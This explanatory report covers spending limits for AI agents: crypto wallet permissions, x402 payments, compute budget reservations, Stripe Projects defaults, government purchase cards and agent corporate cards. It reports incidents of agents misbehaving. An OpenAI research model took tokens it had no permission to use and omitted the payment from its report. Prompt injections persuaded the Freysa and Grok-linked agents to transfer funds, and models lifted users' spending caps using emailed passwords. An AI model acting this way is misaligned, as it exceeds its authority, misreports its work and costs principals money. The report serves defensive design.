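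Customers can revoke an agent's access at any time, but this does not automatically cancel pending orders. The agent's orders expire at the end of the day, so a forgotten one can do damage only until then. Interactive Brokers also warns that browser-based agents get full control of the account "without any controls or limits". An agent that logs in through the website as the customer can presumably trade with everything in the account, not only the cash in the partition.

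## Agents with cryptocurrency wallets

Many cryptocurrency wallets have no company behind them that could cancel an agent's order, as a broker can, or recover a customer's money, as a card issuer often can. The money sits at an address on a blockchain, a shared public record of payments, and whoever holds the address's secret key can sign payments from it. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature is valid and that the address has enough money, and they make the same checks whether the signer is the owner, the owner's agent or a thief.

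*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model took tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The model needed the tokens, which had little real value, to pay fees on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. It could spend them because the wallet's recovery phrase, a set of words that works like a password, was public. The model left the payment out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later in an audit.

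With real money, the delay would have mattered more than it does with a card, because a wallet owner who notices a bad payment can stop later ones but cannot reverse it. The issuers of some tokens can freeze them in a thief's wallet, and thieves sometimes return the money.

### Persuasion, stolen access and plain error

Freysa was a game in which the public tried to persuade an AI agent to give away its money. According to Coinspeaker's *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole* (2024), it opened on 22 November 2024 with a single rule, that the agent must never transfer its funds. Within a week, the 482nd message persuaded the agent to transfer everything it held. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* puts the sum at $47,316.05, which the winner kept, as the game's designers intended.

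The rule was a soft limit, which has to work every time. If an agent resists 99.8% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it still has a 62% chance of failing at least once in 482 attempts. Freysa's players had to pay for each message. The first cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, so the last cost about $420. At that price, a message was worth sending if it had at least about a 0.9% chance of winning the pool. If an agent reads public posts for free, attackers have reason to try messages with a much lower chance of success.

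Persuasion has also worked outside a game. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that an attacker used prompt injection to take about $200,000 in tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The wallet was on Bankr, a service that carries out trades requested in plain language. An earlier version of Bankr ignored Grok's messages to prevent this, but its developers did not carry the protection over to the latest version. A developer said 80% of the money had been returned and the attacker might keep the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw.

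AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $106,200, on 18 March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, which treats the details as allegations, an attacker got into the agent's dashboard and queued two fraudulent instructions. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the agent's maintainer said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that the team paused the dashboard and moved its keys. Training an agent to distrust strangers does little against this kind of attack, because the instructions arrive through a channel the agent is supposed to trust. A spending cap would have helped only if the attacker couldn't raise it from the same dashboard.

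An agent called Lobstar Wilde seems to have lost tokens simply by mistake. ForkLog reports that on 20 February 2026 its developer, Nik Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and gave the wallet 5% of the supply. Two days later, a user of the social network X asked for 4 SOL, about $300, for medical treatment. The agent sent him all the tokens the strangers had given it.

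The developer said the agent's session had reset and it had lost track of its balance, according to Rabbit's *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* (2026). Observers suspected a decimal or interface error, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Estimates of the tokens' value range from $250,000 to about $442,000. The recipient sold some for about $40,000, and he might have struggled to sell the rest at the quoted price, since large sales push down the price of a small token.

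The prefunded balance of $50,000 limited the agent's possible losses only until it received gifts of tokens. Anyone can send tokens to a public address, and these gifts raised the amount the agent could lose to about $300,000, even at the lower estimate. A $500 per-transaction cap enforced outside the model would have let the agent send $300 but blocked the token transfer, if the software had a reliable price for the tokens.

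### A spending permission, field by field

*APort Vault* (2026) points out that the model can decline to request a bad transfer, or something between the model and the money can block it. On a blockchain, a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain and moves money according to fixed rules, can block transfers. The principal keeps the money in an account that the contract controls, and the agent gets a separate key that only lets it request payments from the contract.

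The contract checks each payment against a spending permission that the principal has approved. Designs differ, but a basic permission has five fields. The example below lets an agent spend 100 USDC a day until the end of the year. USDC is a token that its issuer keeps at about one dollar.

| Field | Example | What the contract checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spender | The agent's address | The request comes from this address |
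| Token | USDC | The payment is in this token |
| Allowance | 100 | The payment and the earlier ones in the same period total no more than 100 |
| Period | One day | Whether a new day has begun, which resets the total to zero |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026 | The date has not passed |

Suppose the agent has spent 70 USDC today and requests another 40. The spender, token and date are all correct, but the total would be 110, which is over the daily limit, so the contract refuses the whole payment. A request for 30 would go through. The contract then updates the total and moves the money in a single step, so the next request is checked against the new total without the lag in Stripe's running total for cards.

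The expiry date limits the damage if the principal forgets about the agent. A permission to spend $100 a day from 1 December to the end of the month can cost at most $3,100, even if nobody checks the account. If someone steals the agent's key, the thief can take at most $100 a day until the principal revokes the permission or it expires. The contract applies the same limit whether a payment results from persuasion, stolen access or error.

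Each field can still leave a gap:

- The token field keeps the agent away from everything else in the account. With a permission for SOL only, Lobstar Wilde could not have sent the gifted tokens.
- The allowance is a number of tokens. For USDC that is nearly the same as dollars, but an allowance of 0.05 ether doubles in value if the price of ether doubles.
- Contracts count in tiny units, and the size of the unit varies. USDC usually has six decimal places and ether has 18. A programmer who uses 18 places for a 100 USDC allowance has authorised $100 trillion, which is no limit at all.
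- Each permission has its own total. An agent with the same $100 permission on two blockchains can spend $200 a day.

None of the five fields restricts who receives the money, so the principal also needs an allowlist of recipients. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 test runs in which Claude models operated a wallet, some of them with prompt injections. The models did not act on most of the injections, but both models tested tried to deposit money with a fake service. An allowlist enforced in code blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, language models acting as judges approved the deposit.

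The permission also protects the principal only if the agent can't change it without the principal's approval. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine out of ten leading models lifted users' spending caps when they had access to one-time passwords in the user's email, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The principal should therefore keep the key that changes the permission on a device the agent can't use, and should not let the agent read the messages that confirm a change.

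### Fixed and rolling windows

The permission in the example uses a fixed window, which resets at midnight like Stripe's daily cap. The agent, or an attacker who controls it, can therefore spend $100 at 11:58 p.m. and another $100 at 12:01 a.m. without breaking the limit of $100 a day.

With a rolling window, the contract checks each payment against what the agent has spent in the previous 24 hours and refuses it if the new total would exceed $100. An agent that spends $100 at 11:58 p.m. can't spend anything more until 11:58 p.m. the next day. If it spends $60 at 10 a.m. and $40 at 8 p.m., it can spend up to $60 from 10 a.m. the next day and another $40 from 8 p.m.

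The disadvantage of a rolling window is that it must store the time and amount of every recent payment, while a fixed window stores only the current day and one total. Storing data on a blockchain costs money, so a rolling window may be too expensive for an agent that makes thousands of payments a day. A cheaper version keeps one total for each hour and adds up the totals for the current hour and the previous 24. It never allows more than $100 in any 24 hours, but it sometimes makes the agent wait up to an hour longer than necessary.

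Another cheap method is to refill the allowance gradually. The agent starts with $100 and regains about 7 cents a minute, up to a maximum of $100. The contract needs to store only the amount left and the time of the last payment. The table shows the most an agent can spend under each method if it starts at the worst possible moment.

| Method, with a limit of $100 a day | In 5 minutes | In 8 hours | In 24 hours |
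| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed window | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Gradual refill | $100.35 | $133 | $200 |
| Rolling window | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Gradual refill prevents the midnight burst but still allows $200 over a full day, so it suits a principal who checks the account every few hours. If only fixed windows are available, an allowance of $50 a day limits spending in any 24 hours to at most $100, but $50 may be too little for the agent's work on an ordinary day.

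### ERC-8004 does not limit spending

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, contains no spending limits, although *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and pay, credits it with spending limits and revocation mechanisms. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* sets up three public registries, which identify agents, collect feedback on them and record independent checks of their work. It describes payments as "not covered here". Ethereum has also published a version that explicitly leaves out payment systems such as x402.

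The feedback registry could still help a principal decide which agents to put on an allowlist. Clients rate an agent from 0 to 100, and anyone can read the scores. But a dishonest seller can create fake clients to raise its own score, and according to the standard, unfiltered averages are vulnerable to this. A principal should count only ratings from clients it has reason to trust. Even a seller that deserves a score of 95 can overcharge, so the wallet still needs a spending limit.

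### Paying for one web request at a time

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase started, lets an agent buy data or a service without opening an account with the seller. It takes its name from 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". A purchase has four steps:

1. The agent requests a page or a piece of data.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and payment instructions that software can read.
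3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent sends the request again.
4. The seller's payment service, called a facilitator, settles the payment on the blockchain, and the agent gets its data.

The seller names the price in the second step, and no step checks it against the buyer's budget. A spending limit therefore has to act either in the third step, before the wallet signs, or in the account that holds the money.

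Fireblocks's agent has no cap of its own. Its spending is limited by the balance of its account, called a vault, and by policy rules that Fireblocks's servers check before signing a payment. The rules can require a person to approve large payments on a phone. Fireblocks recommends a separate vault for each agent or team, so that an attacker who takes over one agent can't reach the others' money. It also recommends authorizing an exact amount rather than "up to" a maximum, which leaves the final charge open.

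A period cap should count a payment when the wallet signs it, even if the facilitator hasn't settled it yet, just as it should count a broker's unfilled orders. Otherwise an agent with $10 left could sign twenty $1 payments before the first one appears in its total.

A per-transaction cap is crude at these prices. If a request normally costs five cents, a $1 cap lets a seller charge twenty times as much. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how often agents pay sellers who overcharge. Twelve models each attempted 80 tasks on small budgets, paying simulated sellers in real USDC through x402. When a seller quoted more than its listed price, the agents paid in 60 of 343 cases. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, they paid again in 52 of 108.

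Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it encountered, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, completed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. The researchers scored only one run of each task per model. They work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway the models used.

In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, both Claude models had made 12 purchases at a tenth of a cent each when a seller asked to be paid again for a company's financial data. Sonnet paid again and finished having spent 1.3 cents. Opus refused, bought the data from another seller for one cent, and finished having spent 2.2 cents. The benchmark passed Opus and failed Sonnet, although Sonnet's mistake cost less here than Opus's refusal. The same mistake would become expensive if a seller kept asking for payment, and a spending cap would not reveal the problem until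 the money ran out.

Ordinary software can catch both tricks. Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and prices before each payment. The software around the agent can keep a list of what it has bought, refuse a second charge for the same item and hold any quote above the listed price. Some repeat purchases are legitimate, such as an hourly update of a share price, so the list has to record which version of the data the agent bought.

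Even a perfect wallet limit may cover only a small part of the cost of running an agent. On a separate set of 76 research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.7 cents per question on data and used $2.20 of computing, so its purchases made up about 0.3% of the total cost.

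## Runaway computing bills

An agent's computing bill can grow large before anyone notices. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. The exchange lasted eleven days and cost $47,000, or about $178 an hour. The team had set no budget and did not monitor costs in real time.

### 63 overruns from public reports

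The overruns that users report in public tend to be much smaller. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026. The cases come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Khan searched the reports of 21 popular open-source projects for building agents, using terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept those that described a loss, a specific cause or an admission by the developers.

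Another 47 reports contain no confirmed overrun. Most are requests for a budget feature or admissions by developers that one is missing. Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause.

| Cause | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent keeps retrying a step | 27 | 25% |
| The software doesn't show costs properly | 22 | 20% |
| The text sent with each request keeps growing | 13 | 12% |
| Stored data adds to the cost | 13 | 12% |
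| The software has no working budget feature | 12 | 11% |
| An agent hands work to several others | 11 | 10% |
| The software ignores a setting meant for the model provider | 6 | 5% |
| Images and other media inflate the cost | 6 | 5% |

The shares are rough. A second person sorted the same reports and agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some reports fit two rows, such as one about an agent that keeps retrying because the software ignores its retry limit.

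The largest loss in the catalogue, about $2,150 for a single user, dominates the total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because a fault made it repeatedly shorten its conversation history.

As Khan acknowledges, the catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly because users had complained about cost. It also leaves out closed products such as Cursor, and a company that loses $47,000 may prefer not to post about it on GitHub, so the largest losses are probably missing. Khan also found reports that seemed to qualify in 12 of 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related search terms, but only one person judged those reports.

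Developers fixed several of the faults within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid. This is weak evidence about whether prevention works, because users whose budgets prevented an overrun would have had nothing to report.

### Why nobody knows the cost in advance

The provider charges for each request to a model, known as a call, based on the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model reads and writes. If a step fails, the agent often tries again and pays for another call. It can also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which make their own calls and may start further sub-agents.

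Calls usually become more expensive as a job goes on, because the software sends the history of the job with each one. If every step adds k tokens to the history, then over n steps the model reads

k × (1 + 2 + … + n) = k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. At 2,000 tokens a step and $3 per million tokens, 10 steps cost 33 cents and 100 steps cost $30.30, about 92 times as much. Discounts for repeated text, which Khan puts at 90% for Anthropic's models, lower the bill but don't change how it grows.

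The software can estimate the length of the text it sends, but not the length of the reply. Ye and Tan point out that providers report the full usage only after a call ends. A budget can therefore block the next call, but it can't stop the current one from costing more than expected.

It is still possible to calculate the most a call can cost if the provider lets the caller limit the length of the reply:

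maximum cost = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

Suppose a call sends 10,000 tokens at $3 per million and allows a reply of up to 4,000 tokens at $15 per million. The call can cost at most 9 cents, but with a 500-token reply it costs 3.75 cents. With some models, the bill also includes hidden reasoning, which Khan says can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. If the limit on the reply doesn't cover this reasoning, the principal needs a separate limit for it.

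### Alerts, checks and reservations

An alert only tells someone that spending has reached a certain amount. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that requests continue after an alert but fail once a hard limit is reached. Neon's *Spending notifications* warns customers of its database service that charges also continue after an alert. If an alert about the $178-an-hour loop had arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody had read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the loop would have cost another $11,200.

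Checking spending before each call is safer. Amazon Web Services recommends such checks in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, and advises customers to enforce them as hard limits outside the agent's control loop. But a check that looks only at past spending still allows a call that begins when spending is just below the limit and pushes it over.

Khan tested five common controls on an agent that had a two-cent budget and was stuck in a retry loop. All five let it overspend in all 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps instead of the cost, and the other two added up the cost only after each call. Khan's own software, which refuses a call if its estimated maximum cost doesn't fit the budget, never let the agent overspend. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they are little better evidence than a single run.

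Going over the limit by one call usually costs only a few cents. The overrun can be much larger when several calls run at once, because even a check that uses each call's maximum cost doesn't count calls still in progress, like a period cap that doesn't count unsettled payments. Suppose $4 is left and two sub-agents are each about to make a call that can cost up to $3 and will actually cost $2.50. If both calls are checked before either is charged, both are allowed, and together they cost $5, which is $1 over the limit.

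| Event | Simple check | Reservation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first call asks to start | $3 is less than $4, so it starts | It starts, and the software sets aside $3, leaving $1 |
| The second call asks to start | The balance is still $4, so it starts too | $3 is more than $1, so the software refuses |
| The first call ends | The balance falls to $1.50 | The software returns 50 cents, leaving $1.50 |
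| The second call ends | The balance falls to −$1 | The second call never ran |

Replacing the reserved maximum with the actual cost is called settlement. The software has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, just like a smart contract that enforces a spending permission.

Khan reproduced this kind of overrun with three parallel calls that cost 23 units each, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The budget was 60 units. With a simple check, all three calls ran and spent 69 units in every trial. When each call had to reserve 31 units, only one ran, although two would have cost 46. A second call could have run after the first settled, which left 37 units. For work that isn't urgent, queuing a call that doesn't fit the remaining budget therefore makes more sense than refusing it.

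High estimates also leave part of the budget unspent. In another of Khan's tests, an agent with a budget of five cents completed 22 of 40 tasks and stopped after spending 4.04 cents. The rest would have paid for about five more tasks at their average cost, but it did not cover the reservation for one. Khan's default method reserves about six times the actual cost on average. Asking the provider to count the tokens first makes the estimate almost exact, but adds one to two seconds to each call.

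If the connection breaks during a call, the software may have no record of whether the provider charged for it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that releases the budget reserved for a call only if the call definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, the system counts the whole reservation as spent. This can waste part of the budget, but assuming that nothing was spent could let an agent with a bad connection overspend repeatedly.

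Settlement also relies on the provider to report usage correctly. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it charged, and about two-thirds of the sessions went over budget. The principal should therefore compare the software's total with the provider's invoice from time to time.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Under Ye and Tan's basic rule, the sub-agents' budgets must not add up to more than the budget of the agent that assigns the work. They suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve and dividing the rest equally or by each task's expected difficulty. With $10 and a 10% reserve, three sub-agents get $3 each. If one finishes after spending $1.20, its remaining $1.80 goes back to the reserve for the others to use.

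The rule limits the budgets that sub-agents receive, but a sub-agent can still exceed its budget. Ye and Tan report that the rule held in all 50 runs of a three-agent research system, but in one run an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it.

A program can also break the rule by accident. If it stores a $9 budget as an ordinary number and gives a copy to each of three sub-agents, they can spend $27 in total. Khan prevents this with a "Budget" type in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data. The program can pass a Budget on or split it, but can't copy it. Splitting a $9 Budget into $3 and $6 uses up the original. If the code later spends the original $9, or gives the same $3 to two sub-agents, the compiler rejects it before it can run.

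This protects against programming mistakes, but it doesn't make the limit stricter. An ordinary counter did just as well in Khan's tests when the programmer had written the reservation step correctly. None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust for its framework. The protection also works only within one running program, so a company whose agents run on several servers needs a shared record of what they have spent as well.

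*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that transfers money between agents while the program runs. When an agent with $10 gives a sub-agent $3, the first agent has $7 left. The library also prevents an agent with a limited budget from giving a sub-agent an unlimited one.

Version 0.0.3 of Concordat had a fault that broke this protection, because it accepted negative amounts. An agent with $10 could give a sub-agent −$5 and end up with

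$10 − (−$5) = $15

The two budgets still added up to $10, so a check of the total would have found nothing wrong. But nobody had to pay back the sub-agent's −$5, and the first agent could spend $15. The same version also let agents keep running after their dollar budget ran out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults. Khan's Budget type prevents the first fault by using numbers that can't be negative.

Zhang's system charges each expense to the agent that incurred it and to every agent above it. Three sub-agents could each have a $5 limit under a parent with a $10 limit, because the parent's limit caps their total spending at $10. This is more flexible than splitting the money in advance, but a busy sub-agent can use up money that the others need. When four sub-agents shared a five-cent budget in one of Khan's tests, one made 11 calls and another made only two.

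### The $100 default in Stripe Projects

Agents can also commit their principals to monthly bills for hosting, databases and other services. Stripe Projects lets a developer's agent sign up for such services and pay for them through a command-line program. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites and sells domain names, joined the service in April and reports that, by default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month per provider.

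Cloudflare presents the limit as an answer to customers who worry that an agent will "go a bit overboard" and buy dozens of domains. Stripe lets users set a separate limit for each provider. Banna writes in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* that this helps prevent an agent from spending the whole budget in one place. Neither Cloudflare nor Banna explains why the default is $100. Kernel, another provider, tells customers that the default is often $50.

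Banna counts 49 providers in Stripe Projects, so an agent that used them all could spend $4,900 a month without exceeding the $100 limit for any one of them.

Stripe's *projects billing* describes a single command that users can run to raise the limit. The command sets a monthly limit for all providers or for a particular one. According to Stripe, a provider's own limit takes precedence over the global limit, so a hosting company with a $200 limit can probably charge $200 even if the user's global limit is $50.

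The default limit also works as a rough approval step for expensive plans. Kernel's Start-Up plan costs $200 a month, so the payment fails unless someone has raised the limit. But the program that the agent uses to buy services also includes the command for raising the limit. If the agent can run that command without a person's approval, it can get past the limit on its own.

Cloudflare suggests that customers set up budget alerts when they raise the limit, but an alert is a poor substitute for the old limit if nobody is available to read it.

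### The cost of stopping halfway

A hard limit can also stop an agent that is working properly. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt live services. Unless someone raises the limit, requests keep failing until the next month, so a customer-service agent that reaches it on the 10th could be unavailable for about three weeks. A limit on the whole organisation stops every project, including those that did not overspend. Separate limits for each project reduce this risk.

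Whether to continue a single job should depend on the remaining cost, not on what the agent has already spent. Suppose a finished report is worth $30, and the agent reaches its $8 limit with $2 of work left. Spending the $2 is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 2/30, or about 7%. The chance may well be lower than that if the agent has failed at the same step forty times, but it is probably much higher if the agent is merely slow.

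A spending limit can stop a useful job that costs more than expected as well as a runaway one, so it is usually better to pause the job and ask a person than to end it. AWS offers a similar pause for whole projects, which it reactivates when the customer raises the limit. A pause is most useful if the software has saved the finished work, because otherwise the agent may have to pay for that work again.

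Some jobs are worse half done than not started. If an agent stops while moving a customer database, for example, some records may be in the old system and some in the new one. The principal can reduce this risk by reserving part of the budget for finishing or undoing the current step.

AWS recommends slowing agents down as they approach their daily budget, and reserving abrupt cutoffs for sessions that are out of control. If the team with the $47,000 bill had slowed its agents to a tenth of their speed, the same eleven days would have cost about $4,700. That money would still have been wasted on a useless conversation, so a team that slows its agents down also needs a limit on total spending.

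Ye and Tan tested the effect of limits on 70 programming problems. Agents with limits used 90% fewer tokens but solved 37 problems instead of 42, a difference that could be due to chance. The reported average of 3,461 tokens and its variance imply that no run reached the budget of 50,000 tokens per problem. The saving must therefore have come from allowing these agents only three rounds of revision instead of six and telling them in their instructions how much of the budget they had used.

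If the difference of five problems is real, each additional solution took about 436,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that is about 44 cents, less than a person paid $30 an hour earns in a minute.

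## Purchase cards, first for employees and now for agents

Long before AI agents could buy things, employers had to decide how much a buyer may spend without asking. The US government has let employees buy small items with a purchase card for more than thirty years. Card spending rose from $527 million in 1993 to $19.5 billion in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. Auditors have checked these purchases repeatedly, so there is far more evidence about spending limits for employees than for agents.

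### The $15,000 threshold

A federal employee with a purchase card can buy directly from a seller if the purchase does not exceed the micro-purchase threshold. The threshold has been $15,000 for most purchases since October 2025, according to *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025) from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the card programme. Construction, some services and emergency operations have different thresholds.

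Purchases above the threshold need a formal procedure. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the current version of the government's purchasing rules, an official who approaches suppliers directly must ask at least three for quotes. Below the threshold, one seller is enough if the price seems reasonable. According to the rules, checking the price of a small purchase may cost more than the overcharging it would catch, so buyers need to check only if they don't know the market or have reason to suspect the price.

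The approval-threshold formula uses the same reasoning. If collecting quotes takes $750 of staff time and saves an average of 5% of the price, it pays for itself only on purchases above $15,000. The government arrived at its figure differently. The Federal Register (2025) describes the increase from $10,000 as part of a regular adjustment of thresholds, so it is not evidence that cardholders had become more reliable. A draft of the annual defence bill would raise the threshold again, to $25,000, according to Textiles and Trade's *Chairman's Mark of NDAA FY 2027* (2026).

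Individual cards can have lower limits. According to GSA's *Card / Account Holders and Approving Officials Purchase Training*, each card has a single-purchase limit (a per-transaction cap) and a monthly limit (a period cap). An agency coordinator sets both, and they are hard limits because the bank declines any payment that exceeds either. The coordinator can also restrict the number of payments and block certain types of seller, and many agencies require a manager's approval before each purchase.

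Other employers use similar cards with lower limits. The University of Louisville's default limits are $4,500 per transaction and $15,000 a month, according to its *spending limits and guidelines*.

### Splitting a purchase

The purchasing rules forbid an employee who needs $20,000 of office furniture from splitting the purchase into two payments of $10,000, even though the bank would approve both if the monthly limit allowed it. Schwabe's *Part 13* (2025) compares an older version of the rules with the current one. The older version specifically banned splitting a purchase to avoid the requirements above the micro-purchase threshold, while the current one more broadly bans dividing a purchase merely to use a particular procedure.

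Whether two payments are a split depends on what the buyer knew when making the first. The US Army's *Split Purchases* gives the example of a cardholder who receives a request for $6,000 of goods on Monday and another for $5,000 from the same seller on Wednesday. If the cardholder didn't know about the second request on Monday, these are two purchases, even though together they exceed the $10,000 threshold that then applied. If the cardholder had known about the whole need on Monday, they would be a split, although the bank would see the same two payments.

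The Army's rules also cover purchases spread across several sellers, or across several cardholders with the same supervisor. A company with several agents needs a similar rule. Otherwise an agent with a $500 cap could hand parts of a $2,000 order to four others, and none of them would exceed its own limit.

A split purchase may be easier to detect when the buyer is an agent, because software can record the request that led to each payment. It can then add up all payments for the same request, whichever agent made them, and compare the total with the threshold. This works only if the record comes from outside the agent, because an agent that labels its own payments could describe one order as four separate needs.

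### What auditors found

The largest audit figures concern missing records rather than proven fraud. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, randomly sampled 300 micro-purchases from fiscal year 2014 for its report *Government Purchase Cards* (2017). It estimated that 22% (plus or minus five percentage points) lacked complete records of the approval process. The rate was 23% at the Department of Defense and 13% at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

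GAO found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent purchases, both in the sample and in a targeted search of suspicious categories. The sample alone could easily miss rare fraud. If one purchase in a thousand were fraudulent, a random sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of including no fraudulent purchases. The government made over 17 million micro-purchases that year, so about 17,000 would be fraudulent at that rate.

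The Department of the Interior let cardholders make most micro-purchases without recording a request or an approval. When GAO recommended such records, the department replied that they would cost more than they saved. GAO disagreed and suggested broad but limited approvals in advance as a compromise. Total spending was $8.7 billion across 17 million purchases, or about $500 per purchase. If each record took five minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, records for all the purchases would cost about $43 million, or 0.5% of the spending, and would have to prevent more than that in losses to be worthwhile.

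Other audits found both missing records and split purchases:

- An earlier GAO audit of the Federal Aviation Administration identified $5.4 million of improper purchases, some of them split to get around single-purchase limits.
- USPS OIG's *Controls Over Purchase Card Facility Repairs*, by the Postal Service's inspector general, found that 252 of 890 repair payments (28%) lacked supporting documents. It also found three split payments.
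- The Defense Department's inspector general questioned about $105 million of card spending during the pandemic. Cheddar's *50m improperly spent on defense department credit cards during covid pandemic* reports that the department agreed that $52 million was undocumented but denied that the other $53 million was improper.
- The Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) found several purchases that city employees had split to get around their limits.

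Even GSA had trouble with its own purchase cards. Its inspector general found that the agency had no routine way to look for split purchases. Nearly half of the sampled purchases were still unsupported after GSA searched for missing documents, according to Jackson Kelly's *GSA Releases Audit Report of its Purchase Card Program*.

These figures don't give an overall rate of misuse, and auditors often choose programmes or payments that already look risky. Some results are much better. By its own count, the Environmental Protection Agency had no violations between October 2025 and March 2026, according to EPA OIG's *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

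### Corporate cards for agents

In 2026, financial technology companies began offering corporate cards for AI agents. A PYMNTS report tagged with the names of two card companies, Ramp and Mercury, describes cards that let agents buy supplies, book travel and pay vendors without an employee entering the payment details each time. Businesses control these cards with spending limits, seller restrictions and approval policies, much as they do employees' cards.

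Ramp's Agent Cards are more restricted than normal employee cards. According to Ramp's *How to set spending controls for AI agents*, each card works for one agent, one seller and one purchase up to a set amount. The agent also inherits the spending limits and approval steps of the employee who issued the card. For example, if that employee needs a manager's consent for purchases above $150, the agent does too.

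Ramp doesn't give a default dollar limit in its guides, since the amount depends on the purchase. Stripe's default, mentioned earlier, is $500 a day for cards that businesses issue through it. That comes to $15,000 over a 30-day month, which is the same as the university's default for an employee but far too high for an agent that buys only a few phone cables a week.

### One authorisation, step by step

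Suppose a company asks its agent to buy an office chair, and the agent finds one for $180. Ramp's *Virtual cards for AI agents* describes the steps that follow.

1. The agent asks the card issuer's software for a card. The request includes the terms, such as a $200 limit and an expiry time.
2. The issuer compares the request with the company's policies. If it complies, the agent receives a payment token.
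3. The agent enters the token at the shop's checkout, and the shop's payment request travels through the card network to the issuer.
4. The issuer checks the request against the card's terms, in milliseconds, and approves or declines it.
5. If the issuer approves, the card network settles the payment and the company's account pays for the chair. The record can include which agent made the purchase and which budget it belongs to.

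The fourth step consists of several checks, and failing any one of them is enough for the issuer to decline.

| Check | Terms of this card | A payment the issuer would decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | Up to $200 | $1,800, because the agent ordered ten chairs |
| Seller's category | Furniture shops | $180 at an electronics shop |
| Frequency | One payment | A second charge of $180 |
| Region | United States | $180 at a shop abroad |
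| Expiry | One hour | $180 the next morning |

These checks can also block honest purchases. A shop that sends an order in two parcels and charges for each separately would receive only the first payment from a single-use card.

The category check is the least precise because it relies on a four-digit code that describes the seller's business, not the item purchased. If the company allows supermarkets so that its agent can buy coffee, the agent can probably buy gift cards there too. Restricting the card to one named seller doesn't prevent this if that seller is a supermarket.

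How strictly the card limits spending also depends on the second step. The agent asks for a $200 limit, but if company policy allows cards of up to $1,000, a prompt injection could make it ask for $1,000. The agent could then ask for another card, so the issuer also needs to cap the total across all of an agent's cards in each period.

### The final charge

The amount check compares the charge with the card's limit, not with the price the agent agreed to. If the shop quotes $180 for the chair and charges $198, the charge still goes through on a card with a $200 limit. The $20 margin is useful for tax and shipping, but a company that allows it on 500 purchases a year could lose up to $10,000 to overcharging. Fees added later can also push a charge past the card's limit.

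Government cardholders have the same problem. GSA's training tells them to make sure a quote includes shipping and any tax, because they can't go to the bank to dispute a difference between the quote and the bill. They have to pay the bill and ask the seller for a credit.

A company can have software compare each final charge with the quote and report any difference. This won't stop the payment, but the company can use the report to decide which sellers to ask for a refund and which to remove from the allowlist. An employee would have to make the same comparison by hand for every receipt.

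### Renewals

A single-use card can't pay for the second month of a subscription. For recurring charges, Ramp describes cards that work more than once, and suggests that a card for a monthly software subscription might last a year. The card's limit has to be high enough to cover normal changes in the bill, so a seller can raise the price up to that limit without anyone at the company approving it. If a subscription starts at $40 a month and the card allows $100 a month, a $60 increase would cost the company another $720 a year.

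The Army counts a recurring service at its known yearly cost. A service at $1,400 a month therefore exceeds a $15,000 threshold, because it costs $16,800 a year, and the Army considers the monthly payments a split purchase. A company can also count an agent's subscriptions at their full cost, as with the shop lease described earlier.

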